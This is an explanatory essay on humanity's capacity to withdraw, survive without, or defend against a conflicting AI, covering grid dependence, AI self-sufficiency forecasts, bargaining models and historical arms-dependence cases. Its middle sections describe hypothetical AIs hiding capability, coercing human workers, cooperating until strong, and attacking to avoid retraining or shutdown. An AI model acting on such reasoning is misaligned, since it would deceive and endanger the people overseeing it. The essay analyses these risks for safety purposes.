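# Could humans keep the technology and skills to resist an AI that came into conflict with them?

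## What would humans need in order to resist an AI?

Resistance to an AI is people's ability to stop an AI system, live without it, or hold out against it when its actions conflict with what they want. The subject belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. But much of the relevant material comes from the history of states that bought their weapons abroad, the engineering of power grids, and research on skills people lose by relying on machines. Most work in AI safety tries to prevent conflict between people and AI, while resistance concerns what people could do if prevention failed.

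An AI is in conflict with people when it pursues something they want to stop and does not yield when they try to stop it. A chatbot that gives bad advice until its developer corrects it is not in conflict with anyone. An AI does not need to hate people or be conscious to be in conflict with them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual paper without data of its own, argues that a system may select actions that keep it running or bring it more resources simply because those actions help it complete its task. Whether a particular system does this, according to the paper, depends on its design and the limits around it.

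Researchers call an AI misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers or users meant it to have. A rogue AI acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers and users. A misaligned AI is not necessarily rogue, since narrow permissions can keep it harmless. If a person orders an obedient AI to do damage, the conflict is between people, which is a different problem even where the same defences would help. Gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence as institutions come to need them less, is also a different problem, because there is no sudden attack and people may never think to resist.

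### Three degrees of resistance

The mildest form of resistance is withdrawal, in which people take one system out of use by cutting its power, revoking its permissions or isolating its network. Survival without the system requires more, because people have to keep water, food, electricity, medicine and payments flowing after the AI has gone. The hardest form is defence, in which people must defeat or hold off an opponent that fights back, for instance by copying itself, sabotaging repairs or deceiving the people who give the orders. Defenders might use AI of their own, including tool AI, meaning narrow systems with little or no ability to act on their own initiative.

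Withdrawal, survival and defence differ in how long people must keep them up. Withdrawal can take minutes, but people have to survive without the AI until somebody has built a replacement, and defend themselves for as long as the opponent lasts. The three also depend on one another. A government that cannot feed its cities without an AI will hesitate to withdraw it, however good the off switch is. If the AI detects an attempt at withdrawal early, people may have to defend themselves against it.

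Sienicki and Sienicki grant that switching off an AI on known hardware is often a good answer. But this assumes that people notice the dangerous activity in time, that it runs on components they can reach, and that stopping it does not create a greater hazard. They also distinguish a component from the process it takes part in. If other people and other software have already acted on a system's output, shutting down the system may prevent further damage without undoing the earlier damage.

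### Four requirements

Every degree of resistance draws on physical access, know-how, productive capacity and coordination, in different amounts.

Physical access means that people can reach the machines, cables, valves and power supplies that matter. Know-how means that they can tell what is going wrong and do the necessary work. Part of know-how is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and documents do not fully record. Written records alone therefore cannot fully reverse deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task after a machine takes it over. Even competent people may be the weaker party in a knowledge asymmetry, where one side has a much better understanding of the relevant technology or of its opponent.

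Productive capacity means the parts, fuel, tools and factories people use to make and repair things. A society is technologically dependent on a tool or supplier if losing it would cause serious harm before it could be replaced. The remedy is fallback capability, meaning the staff, equipment and practised procedures needed to do a task once the usual system is gone. Coordination means that the people who have these resources can agree on a plan and carry it out together. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society may keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to get them where they are needed. They add that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications.

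| | Physical access | Know-how | Productive capacity | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Reach the hardware, network or power supply | Recognise the danger and find the components behind it | Little, if a substitute is ready | An owner or regulator willing to give the order |
| Survival | Reach plants, pumps and vehicles and work them without the AI | Run services by other methods | Parts, fuel and equipment for months or years | Rationing and mutual aid between industries |
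| Defence | Reach sites that the opponent protects | Anticipate an opponent that may understand the technology better | Replace losses as fast as the opponent causes them | Joint action between states, over channels the opponent does not control |

One requirement can partly substitute for another. Engineers who cannot tell which server runs the dangerous process can cut power to the whole building or region. They then rely on access to the power supply instead of knowledge of the system, but they cause wider damage, which takes productive capacity to repair. This substitution has limits, since spare transformers do not help a utility that employs nobody who can install them.

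Sienicki and Sienicki offer a similar breakdown for the narrower task of intervening in an AI-driven process. They write the capacity to intervene as

$$C_{int} = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)$$

where L is the ability to locate the process, O is how observable its behaviour is, A is the availability of people with effective authority, I is the ability to isolate components, D is the dependence of important functions on the system, and B is independent fallback capacity. They specify neither the function nor any values, so this is a checklist in mathematical notation. Still, it puts dependence in the right place. One might think of D as a matter for the aftermath, once the switch is off and people have to cope. In their scheme it already reduces the capacity to act, because people who cannot bear the aftermath do not use the switch.

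### How an operator can lose a switch that it still owns

For example, suppose a national grid operator brings in an AI to draw up the schedule that determines which power stations run, when, and at what output. The grid needs this schedule because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. At first the AI only advises, and human schedulers compare its plans with their own. The plans are good, so the operator lets the AI direct two million home batteries and car chargers, which no human team could do by hand, and closes some of the reserve plants that used to cover for forecasting errors. The supplier of the old scheduling software stops maintaining it. Experienced schedulers retire, and their successors learn to supervise the AI without ever having drawn up a schedule themselves.

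After ten years, the operator still has the legal authority to disconnect the AI whenever it likes, and physical access to the switch in the control room. But know-how left with the schedulers, and productive capacity shrank as reserve plants closed and the old software fell out of use. Coordination now runs through the AI, since the batteries and chargers respond only to its signals. Disconnecting it would cause blackouts of unknown length. The operator could end up in this position even if the AI never misbehaved and nobody decided to give up control, because each step saved money.

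The more an operator depends on an AI, the more certain it must be that the AI is dangerous before switching it off is worthwhile. Let H be the harm from leaving a dangerous AI running, D the cost of switching the AI off, and p the probability that it is dangerous. If switching off prevents all the harm, an operator who weighs expected costs should do so when p is greater than D/H. With invented figures of 100 billion dollars for H and 5 billion for D, the operator should act once p exceeds 5 per cent. If ten years of dependence raise D to 60 billion, p must exceed 60 per cent. If D exceeds H, the operator should leave the AI running even when certain that it is dangerous.

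Sienicki and Sienicki describe a general pattern in which an organisation keeps its authority and physical access but finds it harder and harder to intervene because it lacks a workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable. Independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise and a tested changeover would all reduce the losses from an interruption, which lowers D in the arithmetic above.

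### The question before modern AI

Samuel Butler explored part of this problem in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose chapters on machines grew out of his newspaper article "Darwin among the Machines". The novel describes a country that destroyed most of its machinery after a scholar persuaded the inhabitants that machines would evolve until they replaced the human race. The Erewhonians acted early, while they could still live without the machines they destroyed, and they spared whatever had been in use for more than 271 years. The scholar also argued that humanity would be extinct within six weeks if it lost every tool and the knowledge of how to make new ones.

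In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground, and a single Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. The people who understood the whole Machine left full directions before they died, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion. The authorities have abolished respirators, which the inhabitants believe they need to survive on the surface. People complain about faults and then get used to them, until the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Amid the panic, the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to learn the workings of the central power station, which is in France. The Machine breaks down without being attacked, and the city dies because it cannot manage survival, the middle degree of resistance. Fiction is not evidence that a real society would decay like this, but the steps match those of the grid example, in which the instructions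 outlast the people who could carry them out and training begins too late to help.

In his BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, mentions turning off the power "at strategic moments" as a way of keeping thinking machines subservient. The passage is about the humiliation people would feel at being outdone even if they kept control, and he does not ask whether turning off the power would work. Another remark in the talk bears on know-how. Turing says that someone who gives a machine its orders need not understand how they lead to its behaviour, just as someone who plants a seed need not understand germination.

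Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that human action works by feedback, so the power to change a machine's course is of no use to people who don't know that they should change it. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who falls because he gets no reliable information about his body's position. If a machine works faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener did not claim that such machines were beyond understanding in principle, only that understanding might arrive long after the machine had finished its task. As with the grid operator, people who depend on a machine need more evidence before they act against it, and the machine's speed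 leaves them less time to gather that evidence. Wiener put some of the blame on people, and in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

Defence became the main concern with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom considered an AI that gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all the others. He also described how such an AI might cooperate while it was weak and turn on people only once they could no longer stop it. Its operators may lack information because the AI has hidden it, rather than because the machine is fast, as in Wiener's account. In that case, waiting for clear evidence is the wrong policy.

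### Four situations

What any of these capacities is worth depends on where the AI runs and who relies on it. Four situations cover most of the range:

- **A hosted model.** One company runs the AI in data centres that it owns or rents. Physical access is easy and few people have to agree, so withdrawal turns mainly on whether the company notices the danger and is willing to act.
- **Scattered copies.** The AI runs on many networks, under different owners and in different countries. This could follow from theft, from the AI copying itself, or from the release of an open-weight model, one whose parameters are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Finding the copies takes know-how, and removing them takes coordination.
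- **An embedded AI.** Most of the economy relies on AI for its daily work. People may know precisely where the machines are and still be unable to do without them, so productive capacity and practised skill matter most.
- **A superior AI with its own industry.** The AI far exceeds human ability and commands mines, factories and power plants of its own. It may be self-sufficient, able to maintain and reproduce itself if all humans were gone. All four requirements are then in doubt at once, and defence is the degree that counts.

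A capacity that is decisive in one of these situations can be nearly worthless in another. A master switch in a data centre can shut down a model hosted there but does little about copies scattered elsewhere. Hand-operated valves and trained crews could keep a country running after the loss of an embedded AI, but an opponent with its own industry could attack both. The situations can also overlap. The AI in the grid example might run in a single building, which would make it easy to reach, even though a whole country depends on it.

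Both hosted and open-weight models exist. AI systems in late 2026 can write software, act through other programs and take part in research. Sienicki and Sienicki describe automated workflows that have gone from an idea through code and experiments to a draft paper, and they report that AI has helped improve computing procedures used in its own development. Those workflows relied on people to set objectives and to provide the computing infrastructure and the means of checking results, and no AI yet has an industry of its own.

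## How long will AI depend on human labour, and what leverage does that give?

Every AI system in use today runs on equipment that people make, power and repair. Miners dig high-purity quartz, and other workers turn it into silicon wafers. Chip factories (fabs) etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, whose makers have suppliers of their own. Ships and lorries carry the materials from one stage to the next. Power station crews and line workers keep data centres supplied with electricity, and technicians replace the pumps, fans and chips that fail.

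In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long AI will depend on human labour. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. She says she doesn't know the real number, and she would like somebody to map the whole chain of work involved and track how the number shrinks.

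### If the work stopped

If everybody in this chain stopped work tomorrow, the electricity would probably fail first, within days or weeks, because power stations need fuel and the grid needs constant adjustment. Data centres have backup generators, but people have to deliver the diesel for them.

Chips would last much longer. If an AI had secured its power and cooling but could get no new chips, and a fraction r of its fleet failed each year, the share still working after t years would be

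$$(1-r)^t$$

If a fleet of AI chips loses 10 per cent of its working chips each year and none are replaced, it halves in about 6.6 years, and about 35 per cent still work after ten. At 25 per cent a year, it halves in about 2.4 years, and about 6 per cent still work after ten. Both rates are illustrative, and the real one depends on how hot and how hard the chips run, and on whether anyone can repair a broken machine with parts from another.

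The number of AIs need not fall with the number of chips, at least at first. In a January 2026 post, Cotra suggests that AIs cut off from new hardware could shrink themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips. If every two years they halved the computing that each copy needs, then even at the faster rate of loss, the 56 per cent of chips left after two years could run about an eighth more copies than at the start. Cotra expects such software gains to run out eventually.

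A boycott of chip supplies would therefore take years to affect the outcome, and people would have to live without the AI in the meantime, perhaps while it fought back. Cutting off its electricity would be faster, provided that people could still reach the power supply.

### When could AI do without people?

Cotra calls AIs self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Her definition covers the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The AIs would have to repair power plants, mine quartz, run chip fabs, find new materials when old ones ran short, and cope with pollution from their own factories. She chose this milestone because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself.

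Whether AI can do without human labour depends on how widely it has been deployed as well as on its ability. An AI might be able to run a power plant through robots, but if people still do that work and few robots exist, it could struggle to build enough of them before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that the gap between ability and deployment would last more than a couple of years, since AI companies and chip makers would have strong reasons to automate. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and that it more likely than not will within ten.

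Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent. He has watched promising machines spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he reported on sidewalk delivery robots that seemed to work well and to be about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but Lee expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless.

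Lee's doubts about humanoid robots concern their hands and durability. A human hand has dense touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. A human body can also work for decades and heals when cut, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is useless to most businesses. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years after somebody builds a good prototype before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. In the meantime, he thinks companies will automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with simpler machines and hire a person for the rest. Cotra says almost fully automated factories already work like this, with somebody standing by to pick things up and put them down.

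Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that the robots mainly lack good brains. If so, progress in AI would make existing robot bodies useful. If annual output started at 10,000 robots and doubled every year, it would pass 10 million after ten years. But the number of robots in service depends as much on how long they last as on how many are made. A steady output of 10 million a year would keep 100 million in service if each robot worked for ten years, but fewer than 200,000 if each broke down for good after a week.

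The two also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know settings and faults that nobody has written down. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this work, since chip production is a bottleneck and automating it would be profitable. She also expects future AIs to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by trial and error. She thinks a superintelligent AI might skip robots and direct laboratory work towards tiny self-replicating machines, some of them partly biological. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks such machines could take decades to develop.

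Lee's examples are delays to real products, and no one has comparable evidence for self-sufficient AI. But chips earn higher margins than sidewalk robots, so chipmaking may not face the same delays. In both forecasts, the leverage from human labour eventually runs out, and it weakens long before then. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society a decade or more before robots can do everything, if willing people with cameras and earpieces carried out its instructions.

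### From getting by to doing better without people

Self-sufficient AI may still be slow and clumsy. In a later post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages in the automation of an industry. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can produce something without people, however badly. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse.

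AI production supremacy is the point at which people are a hindrance at every stage of making and running AI systems, including chips, fabs and power plants. Cotra thinks people would by then be worse than useless at almost any physical task with a measurable outcome, including blowing something up. She expects every country to rely on an entirely automated military at that stage, so AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

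Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives Cotra's median date for AI production parity as mid-2032. The post itself puts a similar milestone, which also covers the ability to win wars, at late 2034. An industry that stops completely without people can't have reached parity, so either date implies that AI could keep running without people, though poorly, somewhat earlier. Both dates are personal judgements, and the post calls its own figures unstable. If either date is right, a country that began training crews and stockpiling parts now would have less than a decade before people stopped being essential to AI.

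### Labour without consent

An AI that needs human workers could get them without humanity's consent. If 40 million people keep AI running, they are about one in 200 of the world's population, and an AI could pay them, deceive them or force them. Many would do the work anyway as part of their ordinary jobs. A technician who replaces a cooling pump is following a work order, and may not know which program issued it or what the data centre is running.

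Cotra thinks AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the AIs need, perhaps in secret. She also thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. In that case, the AIs' need for human labour would protect people from extermination but not from losing their freedom.

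How hard it is to obtain labour this way depends on how many workers an AI needs and where they are. Lee points out that the necessary jobs are scattered, since a resource that comes from a mine in Chile requires somebody at that mine. An AI would need cooperation in many countries at once, which would give many groups a chance to refuse. But if one supplier refuses, the AI may find another that will sell. Cotra worries more about a later stage, when AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people and a few defectors or coerced workers would be enough.

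A strike against an AI would also need workers who know that there is a conflict, agree on what to do about it and can afford to stop working. A strike is hardly needed against a hosted model, since the company can turn it off. Copies scattered across other people's computers rely on labour that those people would pay for anyway. When the AI is embedded in the economy, the power station that supplies it also supplies hospitals, so a strike hurts the strikers and their neighbours. An AI with its own industry would not need human workers, so a strike would not affect it.

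### How people could avoid a war they would lose

People who would probably lose a war against an AI can still deter it from starting one by making its expected losses outweigh its expected gains. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) sets out the standard reasoning about states. War destroys some of what both sides want, so there is usually a division that both would prefer to fighting. Each side's demands depend on what it expects to get from a war.

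Let 100 be the total value of what is in dispute, such as energy and computing power. If an AI would win a war with probability p and suffer losses worth c, then fighting is worth 100p − c to it, and it will accept no less in a settlement. An AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning and expected losses of 5 will therefore accept no less than 85. Suppose that people then strengthen their defences and learn to run essential services by hand, which reduces the AI's chance of winning to 70 per cent and raises its losses to 20. It will now accept 50. People would still probably lose a war, but the most they could keep without fighting has risen from 15 to 50.

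They might not get that much. If war would cost people 20 as well, fighting would be worth only 10 to them, so they would let the AI have up to 90 to avoid it. Both sides would then prefer any split that gives the AI between 50 and 90 to war.

Dependence on human labour can raise c, the AI's losses from war. Suppose an AI were certain to win a war and valued victory at 100, but the fighting would kill technicians and wreck fabs that it valued at 60. It would then accept a settlement worth 40. If it could capture the workers and fabs intact, it would lose less by fighting and would hold out for a better settlement.

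*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar condition using a game between people and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. People choose whether to trust the AGI or shut it down first, and the AGI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AGI expects more from fighting than from cooperating, the only stable outcome is conflict, because people who understand its incentives will not trust it. If it expects less, it cooperates with people who trust it. Making a takeover less rewarding can therefore move the game from conflict towards peace.

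But people would have to know what the AGI expects, and they may not. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), which also uses game theory, notes that even developers cannot directly observe what an AI system values, and that once an AGI surpasses human abilities, people can no longer enforce a cooperative outcome. In the bargaining example, p would then be close to 100 per cent and c close to zero, so the AI would have no reason to accept less than everything.

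### Why a deal may fail

Fearon's model also explains how two sides can go to war when both would do better with a deal: they may disagree about who would win. Suppose an AI and people are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 5 by fighting. If the AI rates its chance of winning at 90 per cent and people rate it at 40, the AI will demand at least 85 and people will concede at most 45, so no split satisfies both. They can't easily resolve the disagreement by sharing information, because each gains by seeming stronger than it is and may need to hide its real plans. Cotra expects a period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common, and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining human workers are. That uncertainty would make this kind of disagreement more likely.

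A deal can fail even if both sides agree about the odds of winning a war, because the odds may change. Suppose people and an AI are dividing something worth 100. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning it all today, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 60 to people and 20 to the AI, so both would be better off with a split of 65 to 35 in people's favour. But both know that in five years the AI will have a 90 per cent chance of winning and would lose only 5 by fighting. It will then demand at least 85, leaving people with no more than 15. If people care mainly about the long-run division, they will prefer to fight now. The AI would promise to stick to 35, but nobody could enforce the promise. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) centres on this inability to commit.

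The leverage that humans get from their labour is strongest now, and it weakens each time a robot takes over a job that AI depends on. People who expect AI to become self-sufficient have a reason to act before it does, and an AI that wants to become self-sufficient has a reason to hide its progress. The AI may also want to attack while it is still weak if it expects its developer to replace it before it grows stronger.

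Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, build a model of this kind for people and AI. Peter Salib is a legal scholar and Simon Goldstein a philosopher. They consider AIs of roughly human ability, strong enough to have some chance of escaping control but weak enough to risk something by trying. Under current law such an AI is property, and its owner will want to replace a system that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80. To the owner this is routine maintenance, but to the AI it is the end of everything it is trying to achieve. "Attack" in their model therefore covers shutdown and retraining by people as well as violence by an AI. The alternative is to ignore the other side and get on with one's own affairs. They chose these payoffs for illustration:

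| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. The model assumes that striking first is a large advantage and that each side gains a lot by removing the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, including an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other.

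Better human defences alone would not end this dilemma. Suppose they cut the AI's reward for attacking peaceful people from 5,000 to 2,500. The AI would then prefer to leave peaceful people alone. But people would still gain by attacking a peaceful AI, and the AI would know it, so both would still attack. Peace becomes stable only if people's reward for attacking a peaceful AI also falls below 3,000, for instance because they would lose the AI's work. The same dependence that made the grid operator reluctant to use its switch would give the AI less reason to fear an attack. Even then, both sides could still attack if each expected the other to.

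Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have little reason to believe a promise never to delete it, because people would have to give something up each day they kept the promise, and those who expect the AI to grow stronger have a motive to break it early. They propose trade instead, and would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A lab might, for example, give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. A contract forbidding a war of extermination would be unenforceable, because nobody would be left to sue. But many small bargains that benefit both sides could make continued peace worth more than victory.

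This works only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even to an AI that is better at everything. Suppose a repair would take an AI an hour of computing that could earn 1,000 dollars if used for research. The AI saves 950 dollars by paying a person 50 dollars to do the repair, even if the person needs all day. The argument no longer holds at AI production supremacy, when, in Cotra's account, people's work doesn't cover the trouble of dealing with them or the cost of their food. Salib and Goldstein also exclude AIs so powerful that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

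### Would a powerful AI simply leave people alone?

A more hopeful view is that even a powerful misaligned AI would probably coexist with people. Animals with conflicting interests seldom wipe each other out. People keep bees to pollinate crops, avoid jellyfish because that is easier than exterminating them, and ignore plankton. Greater ability makes extermination easier, but it also makes trade and avoidance easier, so ability alone is no reason to expect extermination. A cornered group can also do harm out of proportion to its size, and a rational AI would take that into account.

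The last point repeats the bargaining model and holds for as long as people can do such harm. The comparison with bees is weaker. Bees are safe because nobody has a cheap replacement for pollination, whereas companies are trying to build a replacement for human labour. Being ignored can also be fatal, as it has been for many rainforest species that nobody set out to destroy. An AI that kept adding mines and power plants would need land and energy that people also use. Greater ability may make both extermination and avoidance easier, but avoidance won't necessarily remain the easier of the two.

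Unlike jellyfish, people can also build a rival AI. If they made one powerful AI, they could make another with different goals, so the first would have to watch them or keep them away from computers for as long as it otherwise left them alone.

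## What happened to societies that relied on others for weapons and machines?

No country has yet had to manage without an AI that turned against it, but many societies have fought with weapons that only foreigners could make, sometimes against their makers. Five of these societies kept very different amounts of freedom: Native North American peoples who bought European guns, Japan after foreign guns arrived in 1543, Ethiopia before it defeated Italy in 1896, Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982, and Iran after it lost American support for its F-14 fighters in 1979. The same questions apply to each: what it imported and from whom, what it could make or repair, what happened when the supply stopped, and how long it took to find a substitute.

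### Native North America

From the early seventeenth century to the late nineteenth, Native peoples bought muskets, and later rifles and pistols, from Europeans and Americans. No Native society could produce guns or gunpowder, as the historian Brian DeLay pointed out in his review of *Thundersticks*, Silverman's (2016) history of this trade. But Native men learned to make basic repairs and mould lead shot, according to *Firearms and the Violent Transformation of Native America* (Holden 2016), a summary of the book's argument. They also demanded gunsmiths' services as a condition of trade.

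Native peoples bought guns from the English, French, Dutch and Spanish, from competing English colonies, and from Native middlemen such as the Crees and Wichitas, so that no supplier could exploit their need for guns politically. They could stop buying from a trader who refused their terms, and some traders were killed. Native peoples were also the colonies' main source of beaver and otter pelts, deerskins and buffalo robes, so merchants had good reason to keep selling to them. Colonial governments knew how expensive a war would be and often gave munitions as diplomatic presents, so some powerful groups hardly had to pay for them.

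Wartime embargoes on arms sales to Native Americans mostly failed. According to Holden, governments in King Philip's War, the Tuscarora War, Pontiac's War and the Second Seminole War struggled to stop their own people from arming the enemy, even when the penalty was death. Some of the sellers were officials and military men. According to the Los Angeles Times' *When Native Americans were arms dealers* (2016), the Seminoles of Florida had built up an arsenal from Cuban and British traders, and they supplied guns to nearby villages of people who had escaped slavery. When governments did reduce the flow of weapons, they usually needed help from Native allies, whom they had to arm in return.

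### Did dependence on guns cause Native defeat?

Silverman finds that most Native nations were well armed right up to their subjugation, and that some had better guns and were better shots than the troops they faced. He rejects the view that peoples who came to need imported guns fell under the power of the colonists who sold them. *“Allese Rondade”, that is to say, ‘Shoot!’*, a review of his book in Origins, adds that English-speaking governments never managed to use the need for munitions to force Native peoples to give up land.

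This is good evidence that colonists did not win by cutting off the guns. It is weaker evidence that dependence did no harm, because a people can be well armed and still lose control of its economy. White (1983), in *The Roots of Dependency*, argues that this happened to the Choctaws of the Southeast. The new market economy and liquor unsettled their society and made them need more European goods, which they paid for with deerskins until they had depleted the deer. White considers them destitute by the time of their removal in 1830. Miller (1984), in a review with the same title, says the Choctaws, Pawnees and Navajos ended up totally dependent for basic subsistence on a system they could hardly control. If White is right, the Choctaws were vulnerable more because they had little besides deerskins to offer any supplier than because they relied on European goods.

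Van Hoak (1999), in *Untangling the Roots of Dependency*, disputes the extent of the collapse. He argues that the Choctaws adapted and kept some economic independence before and after removal, and that White misinterpreted their traditional self-deprecation. But White and Silverman can both be largely right, since White writes about livelihoods and Silverman about arms.

Rival suppliers could also disappear. France lost its mainland colonies in 1763, and the United States took over Florida from Spain in 1821, so peoples in the Southeast had fewer powers to play off against each other. Having plenty of guns did not save Native nations in the end, but according to Origins, the first groups to fall to rivals or colonial forces were those that had less access to guns or did not want to join the arms race.

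### Japan

Japan needed foreign gunmakers for only about a year. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism (MLIT), gives the usual account, in which a storm drove a ship carrying Portuguese traders to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. The island's lord bought two of their matchlock muskets and told a swordsmith, Yaita Kinbei, to copy them. Historians still argue about the year and about who brought the guns.

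Yaita struggled to make one part of the gun, a screw. He learned how from foreigners who came the following year, as the Nippon Foundation recounts, and Japanese smiths could then produce guns in large numbers. A merchant from the port of Sakai spent a year or two on the island learning the craft before he went home. Within a decade, according to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, several regions had begun making guns, and smiths soon went from copying the guns to making their own improvements.

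Few buyers have been so well placed to copy a weapon. Swordsmiths already worked metal to a high standard, a matchlock has few parts, and the foreigners had no reason to keep the screw a secret. Even so, an expert smith with a sample gun could not copy it until somebody showed him how to make the screw. Gunpowder was a separate problem, because skill with metal does not produce the saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal it needs.

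The Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled from 1603, later restricted foreign trade and the making of guns. Japan had become self-sufficient in matchlocks, but its gunsmiths kept to that design and did not adopt the flintlock or the advances that followed it, so the country's self-sufficiency did not extend to newer guns.

### Ethiopia

Ethiopia relied on imported rifles and still defeated a European army. Menelik II bought arms from Russia, France, Germany, Britain and Italy after he became emperor in 1889, according to Macmillan's textbook *Ways of the World with Sources*. Russia sold them to support a fellow Orthodox country and France to obstruct Italy, according to Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia*.

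Italy was therefore both a supplier and the likely invader. When relations collapsed and Italian sales stopped, Menelik bought more weapons from other suppliers. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, estimates that he may have had as many as 100,000 breech-loading rifles by 1896, though such figures are rough. His army routed an Italian expeditionary force at Adwa that year.

Menelik could quickly replace Italy as an arms supplier because he was already dealing with its rivals. Ethiopian armourers could also adapt foreign rifles. McCollum, who writes about historical firearms, describes a German carbine that an Ethiopian armourer rechambered for a smaller, smokeless cartridge, although that work may date from after the Battle of Adwa. Menelik's policy had a drawback, since he was willing to cede some northern territory to get an agreement with Italy.

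### Argentina

An American arms embargo, imposed because of the military government's killings, led Argentina's navy to buy French Super Étendard strike aircraft instead, according to The National Interest's *Argentina Wielded These French Planes in the Falkland War*. The navy ordered 14, but only five had arrived, along with five air-launched Exocet anti-ship missiles, when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain on 2 April 1982. France then declared an embargo. The aviation website wio.ru reports that the Argentine squadron was still waiting for the French team that was supposed to make the missiles operational.

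Argentine technicians installed the missiles themselves. Declassified British signals in the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands* files record the French view that they could do this in about ten days. They may have had help. *Yet another reason to love the French*, an internet forum post, claims that French technicians already in Argentina kept working despite the embargo. A forum post is poor evidence, but it is a reason not to treat the installation as certain proof of Argentine independence.

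Three of the five Exocet missiles hit ships, according to MiGFlug's *Three Exocets That Terrified the Royal Navy* (2026), and Argentina lost two ways of getting more. It had no second supplier and could not build the missile itself. The interruption lasted only months, but it continued past the end of the fighting in June. In November, The Press' *Argentina to get Exocets* (1982) reported that an Argentine freighter had left France with more Exocets and five more aircraft.

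### Iran

Iran's weapons supplier, the United States, turned hostile and stayed hostile for decades. Under the Shah, Iran arranged to buy 80 F-14 fighters and 633 long-range Phoenix missiles for $2 billion, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Persian Cats*. By late 1978 it had received 284 of the missiles. After the 1979 revolution the American technicians left, as did many Iranian technicians and 27 F-14 pilots. An Iranian officer told the magazine that departing employees of Hughes, the missile's manufacturer, had sabotaged 16 missiles, and that Iran later repaired all 16 with parts stolen from the US Navy.

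In May 1980, the CIA's *Iran* (1980) predicted that few if any of Iran's F-14s would be able to fly after the end of that year. Iraq invaded in September. Iranian crews were flying a dozen or so F-14s on border patrols within days of the first clashes, and were still shooting down Iraqi aircraft in 1986.

Iran kept aircraft flying partly by stripping some to repair others, and it also found parts on the black and grey markets. It bought parts for its Boeing transport aircraft by changing the planes' registrations from military to civilian, according to the CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984), but parts for the F-14 came only from the United States and were almost impossible to obtain. About 120 foreign technicians performed or supervised the most difficult maintenance. Iranian engineers could copy simple parts such as brakes and tyres, according to Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying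 The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why*, but had much more trouble with electronics. The United States briefly supplied Iran with military equipment in the 1980s, while negotiating for the release of American hostages in Lebanon.

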